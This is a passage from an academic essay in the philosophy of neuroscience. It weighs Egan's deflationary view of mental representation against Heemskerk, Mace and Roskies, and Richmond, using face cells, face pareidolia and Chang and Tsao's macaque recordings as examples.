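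Cao agrees with much of this but sees no need to stop neuroscientists from using the word "representation". In some fields it just means the shape of a pattern of neural activity. She worries about the step from one meaning to another. A philosopher may read that the brain contains "representations" and conclude that science has explained how thoughts can be about things. If she is right, some of the disagreement about the outlet may come only from different uses of the word.

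Egan thinks neuroscientists have a causal or informational relation in mind and aren't confused when they use the language of representation. In her view, they use it because it lets them describe a state as accurate or inaccurate. This connects their causal explanations with what they set out to explain, which is how people and animals succeed at tasks like recognising a face or picking up a cup, and why they sometimes fail. Scientists who study digestion don't need this language, because nobody expects a stomach's output to make sense as a rational response to its input.

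Machery replied that if neuroscientists only meant "is causally connected to", they should have been as comfortable with "represents" in the survey as they were with "responds to". The results of Study 4 are also awkward for Egan. If the point of "represents" is to describe brain activity as right or wrong, one might expect scientists to find it useful in a case that looks like an error. She can answer that the word mostly helps readers and funding committees, who want to know what the research has to do with cognition, and that neuroscientists don't much care whether a state is accurate.

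### Content as a gloss

Egan has developed this deflationary position for years, most recently in her book *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025). She holds that scientists ascribe content to a neural state to serve an explanation, and that content isn't a further property of the state. Orlandi's (2026) review, *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, describes the view as an alternative to both realism about representation and fictionalism, which treats representation as a useful pretence. Egan thinks that the vehicles are real physical structures that carry out computations, and that only their content depends on the scientist.

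Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, sets out her argument in order to criticise it. In slightly simplified form, it goes as follows:

1. Content explains something only if it belongs to the scientific theory itself, which Egan calls the "theory proper".
2. To belong there, content has to meet two conditions. The theory must use it to tell one state from another, and a natural relation between the state and the world must determine it.
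3. Content fails the first condition, because theories tell states apart by the mathematical functions they compute.
4. Content fails the second condition, because scientists choose it partly for practical reasons.
5. Therefore, content is not part of the theory and doesn't explain anything.

Egan's example for the first condition is a mechanism that helps the visual system detect edges by computing a function that sharpens gradual changes in brightness. The same mechanism could compute the same function in surroundings where its output correlated with something other than edges. Scientists would then assign it a different content, although its computation had not changed.

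According to Egan, the theory itself needs three parts: the function that the mechanism computes, the structures and steps by which it does so, and facts about what its states normally correlate with in the environment. Content belongs to what she calls a "gloss", which helps people understand the theory. A scientist who says that activity in the FFA represents faces could equally have said "face-like shape" or "two dots above a curved line", since the activity correlates with all three. "Face" is simply the best way to tell readers that the research is about recognising people.

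Imagine a mechanism in a person's brain that adds one point for a dark spot on the left, one for a dark spot on the right and one for a dark shape below them. It responds if the total is 3. Both a face and an outlet get 3 points, and the mechanism adds correctly in both cases. Suppose that in the person's usual surroundings, 95% of the things that get 3 points are faces. These facts explain why the person normally detects faces and why the outlet produces the same response. If a scientist adds that the mechanism misrepresents the outlet, they are comparing its response with the capacity they wanted to explain, which was detecting faces. They haven't identified another cause of the response. If they had wanted to explain how people detect arrangements of dark spots, they would have described the same response as a success.

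So Egan can agree that something has gone wrong when the person fails to tell an outlet from a face, and she says that the theory itself has to explain such failures. But she denies that a false state in the brain is part of the explanation. Her view goes further than pluralism about tasks, on which content can still be part of an explanation once someone has chosen a task.

Random firing could cause a different kind of failure. If it made the mechanism respond to a blank wall, the mechanism would have added wrongly, and on Egan's view the function it computes isn't just a gloss. But a slightly different function would fit that response exactly, as with the network that got one clock and plate wrong, so Egan needs a reason to prefer the simpler function.

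### Two kinds of face cell

Heemskerk accepts both of Egan's conditions but argues that some research meets them. His example is a 2017 study in which Chang and Tsao recorded from face cells in macaques. They marked landmarks, such as points along the hairline and around the eyes, by hand on 200 photographs of faces. They then used statistics to find the dimensions along which faces differ most, and kept 25 for shape and 25 for appearance, which includes skin texture and colour. The first shape dimension combines changes in hairline, face width and eye height.

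A face is then a list of 50 numbers. Like Shi and colleagues, Chang and Tsao modelled a cell's response as a weighted sum (a dot product) of such numbers.

With one shape dimension and one appearance dimension, a cell that responds only to shape would have the weights (1, 0), and a cell that responds only to appearance would have (0, 1). For a face with the values (3, −2), the first cell gives 3 and the second gives −2. Both cells compute a dot product, but one describes the face's shape and the other its appearance. Chang and Tsao found that cells in the middle lateral patch (ML) and its neighbour mostly respond to shape, while those in the anterior medial patch (AM) mostly respond to appearance. They say the patches differ in what their cells encode, not how they encode it. Heemskerk concludes that Chang and Tsao distinguish the cells by content, since the function is the same.

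Egan could reply that the functions are not the same, because the weights differ. Heemskerk answers that the weights depend on what each cell responds to in the world, not on any mathematical principle, and that if we leave this out, we can't explain how the cells help a monkey recognise a face. But Egan already allows the theory to include facts about what a cell's activity normally correlates with. She can say that one cell's activity correlates with shape and the other's with appearance, without saying that either represents anything.

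Heemskerk therefore needs a state's content to include less than everything the state correlates with. Faces usually appear with hands, so a face cell's activity correlates with hands too, but hands don't help anyone recognise a face. He proposes two limits. The brain must be able to detect what a state represents, and later stages must be able to decode it from the state. If downstream neurons can't use some difference in a cell's firing, that difference isn't part of the content, even if an experimenter can use it. Neither limit depends on which description a scientist finds convenient.

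Heemskerk also has to show that a change in content would change the system. He imagines a world in which faces lose their distinctive shapes but each gives off a particular sound, and the face cells come to respond to these sounds. The animal either can no longer recognise faces or recognises them in a new way, so in both cases something about the system has changed. But the example doesn't clearly separate content from computation. He says the function would have to change as well, since the cells' weights would now apply to sounds. Egan could say that the change in function explains everything that happens to the animal, and that "shape" and "sound" only describe what has changed around it.

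Heemskerk says that Chang and Tsao define shape precisely and testably but don't define "face" that way, so saying that these cells represent faces is still a gloss. Even if he is right, the response to an outlet may not be an error. A cell tuned to the height of the eyes might correctly represent the height of an outlet's slots. It would misrepresent them if it signalled that they were higher than they are. Chang and Tsao's measurements describe differences between faces, so they don't directly show what the right value for an outlet would be.

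The limits on content also make it harder to defend "face" as the content of the response. If neither the face cells nor the later stages can tell a certain outlet from a face, they can't detect or decode the difference between "face" and "face-like thing". A realist who ties content closely to what the brain can discriminate may find that the brain makes few mistakes of this kind.

There are also empirical problems. Chang and Tsao reconstructed faces from the activity of about 200 cells and think the brain probably reads the cells in a similar way, but Heemskerk accepts that this needs further testing. More recent recordings from ML and AM suggest that a cell's weights for faces change about a tenth of a second after the picture appears. If so, the content of the cell's response would presumably change too.

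### Finding the vehicle

In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Mace and Roskies argue that Egan can't be a realist about vehicles while treating content as a gloss. The brain is full of signals, and nothing about them shows where one vehicle ends and another begins. Researchers usually start with a possible content, such as a feature of a picture, and look for activity that correlates with it. They may then decide that the timing of the spikes matters rather than their rate, or that they should look at a population rather than a single cell. This changes what they take the vehicle to be, and they may revise the content and the computation too.

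Neither of the two neurons described earlier prefers faces on its own, and the pattern across both is interesting only when we ask how the brain could use it to distinguish faces from other things. Similarly, whether an outlet produces the same state as a face depends on which differences between patterns we decide to ignore.

Egan can answer that scientists may need content to find a vehicle without needing it in the finished theory. Mace and Roskies allow that a complete theory might describe brain tissue in purely causal terms, but they think an account of scientific practice can't leave out content when it is so central to how scientists build their theories. They expect Egan's position to turn into either pragmatism or realism about both vehicles and content. If it turned into pragmatism, even the claim that the outlet produced "the same response" as a face would partly depend on the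 researcher's purposes.

### Using the world to model the brain

Richmond thinks that philosophers have asked the wrong question. They assume that when scientists explain things by talking about representations, the explanation works by attributing a special property to the brain, and they argue about what that property is. He proposes asking instead what this way of talking helps scientists do.

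Suppose someone finds an unfamiliar computer on a beach. They will probably describe its electrical signals as 1s and 0s and its circuits as doing logic or arithmetic. This gives them a simple model of the machine. If the circuits add, for example, signals for 2 and 3 should lead to a signal for 5. They can test this without a theory of what makes a signal stand for a number. Richmond thinks neuroscientists do the same when they describe the brain in terms of the world. Certain visible features usually occur with faces. If brain states that correlate with those features reliably lead to a state that correlates with faces, then the relation between the features and faces is a good model of what the brain does.

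But the model fails for the outlet, because the brain gives a face response when there is no face. Richmond compares this with the way mineralogists describe ideal crystals and call real ones imperfect when they don't fit. Calling the response a misrepresentation marks it as a departure from the pattern the model is meant to explain. Scientists can ignore such departures if they come from tiredness or noise, but they may want to include face pareidolia in the model because it reveals something about how the brain detects faces. Whether they then call the response correct or incorrect depends on which is more useful for modelling.

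Some descriptions of what a neural response represents are still better than others. Some cells in a rat's hippocampus seem to represent where the animal is, but their activity also correlates with which way it is about to turn. Researchers found that this second correlation exists only because the animals shift to one side before turning, so location is the better model. Richmond would settle a dispute about what the FFA represents in the same way, by asking which tasks it contributes to and whether it uses processes that are specific to faces.

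Richmond calls himself a realist because he thinks the neurons, their activity and the causal structures in the models are all real. But he doesn't think the explanations depend on a property of representing. In the same way, an ecologist can truly say that there are fewer fish in a river because there are fewer trees on its banks, even if biologists can't say what all fish or all trees have in common. On Richmond's account, representational language helps scientists find a theory, whereas Egan's gloss comes in when they connect the theory with what they wanted to explain.

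A realist about content can object that the frog goes hungry when it snaps at a pellet, however scientists find it useful to model frogs. Richmond and Egan can both accept that the frog fails to get food and that its brain caused the failure. The realist has to show that saying the frog falsely represented the pellet as food explains something that the causes of its behaviour and its failure to get food do not. It might explain the pattern in the frog's mistakes, since the frog does with many different pellets what would have worked with a fly. Shea thinks that content captures real patterns of this kind. Egan would say that the computation, and what its output normally correlates with, already explain them.

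### What would count as evidence

Suppose researchers found that a later brain region uses FFA activity to start identifying a person, that blocking this region stops people from recognising anyone, and that an outlet triggers the same process. Suppose they also found that successful recognition shaped the connection during childhood. Shea would take this as strong evidence that the FFA activity means "face" and is false when an outlet causes it. Heemskerk would want a precise definition of what the later region decodes, and a test of what happens when only that changes. Richmond would ask whether a model that treats outlets as exceptions predicts more, or explains more simply, than one that treats them as part of what the FFA detects.

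Egan could accept every one of these findings as a fact about computation, causes and correlations. Changing her mind would require a successful theory that can't distinguish its states, or explain what they do, without mentioning their content. More recordings of the same kind wouldn't provide that evidence. Mace and Roskies look at how researchers identify vehicles. It would count against them if researchers regularly identified vehicles from the brain's causal structure alone, and only afterwards worked out how they relate to the world.

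Machery pointed out that one could test Krakauer's claim about the stretch reflex by analysing the text of many papers. If scientists write "represents" more often about the prefrontal cortex than about the spinal cord, even when their experiments show the same kind of correlation, that would support the idea that they choose the word based on their topic and not their evidence. It wouldn't show that neurons in the prefrontal cortex have no content, since scientists could use the word for a poor reason and still be right.
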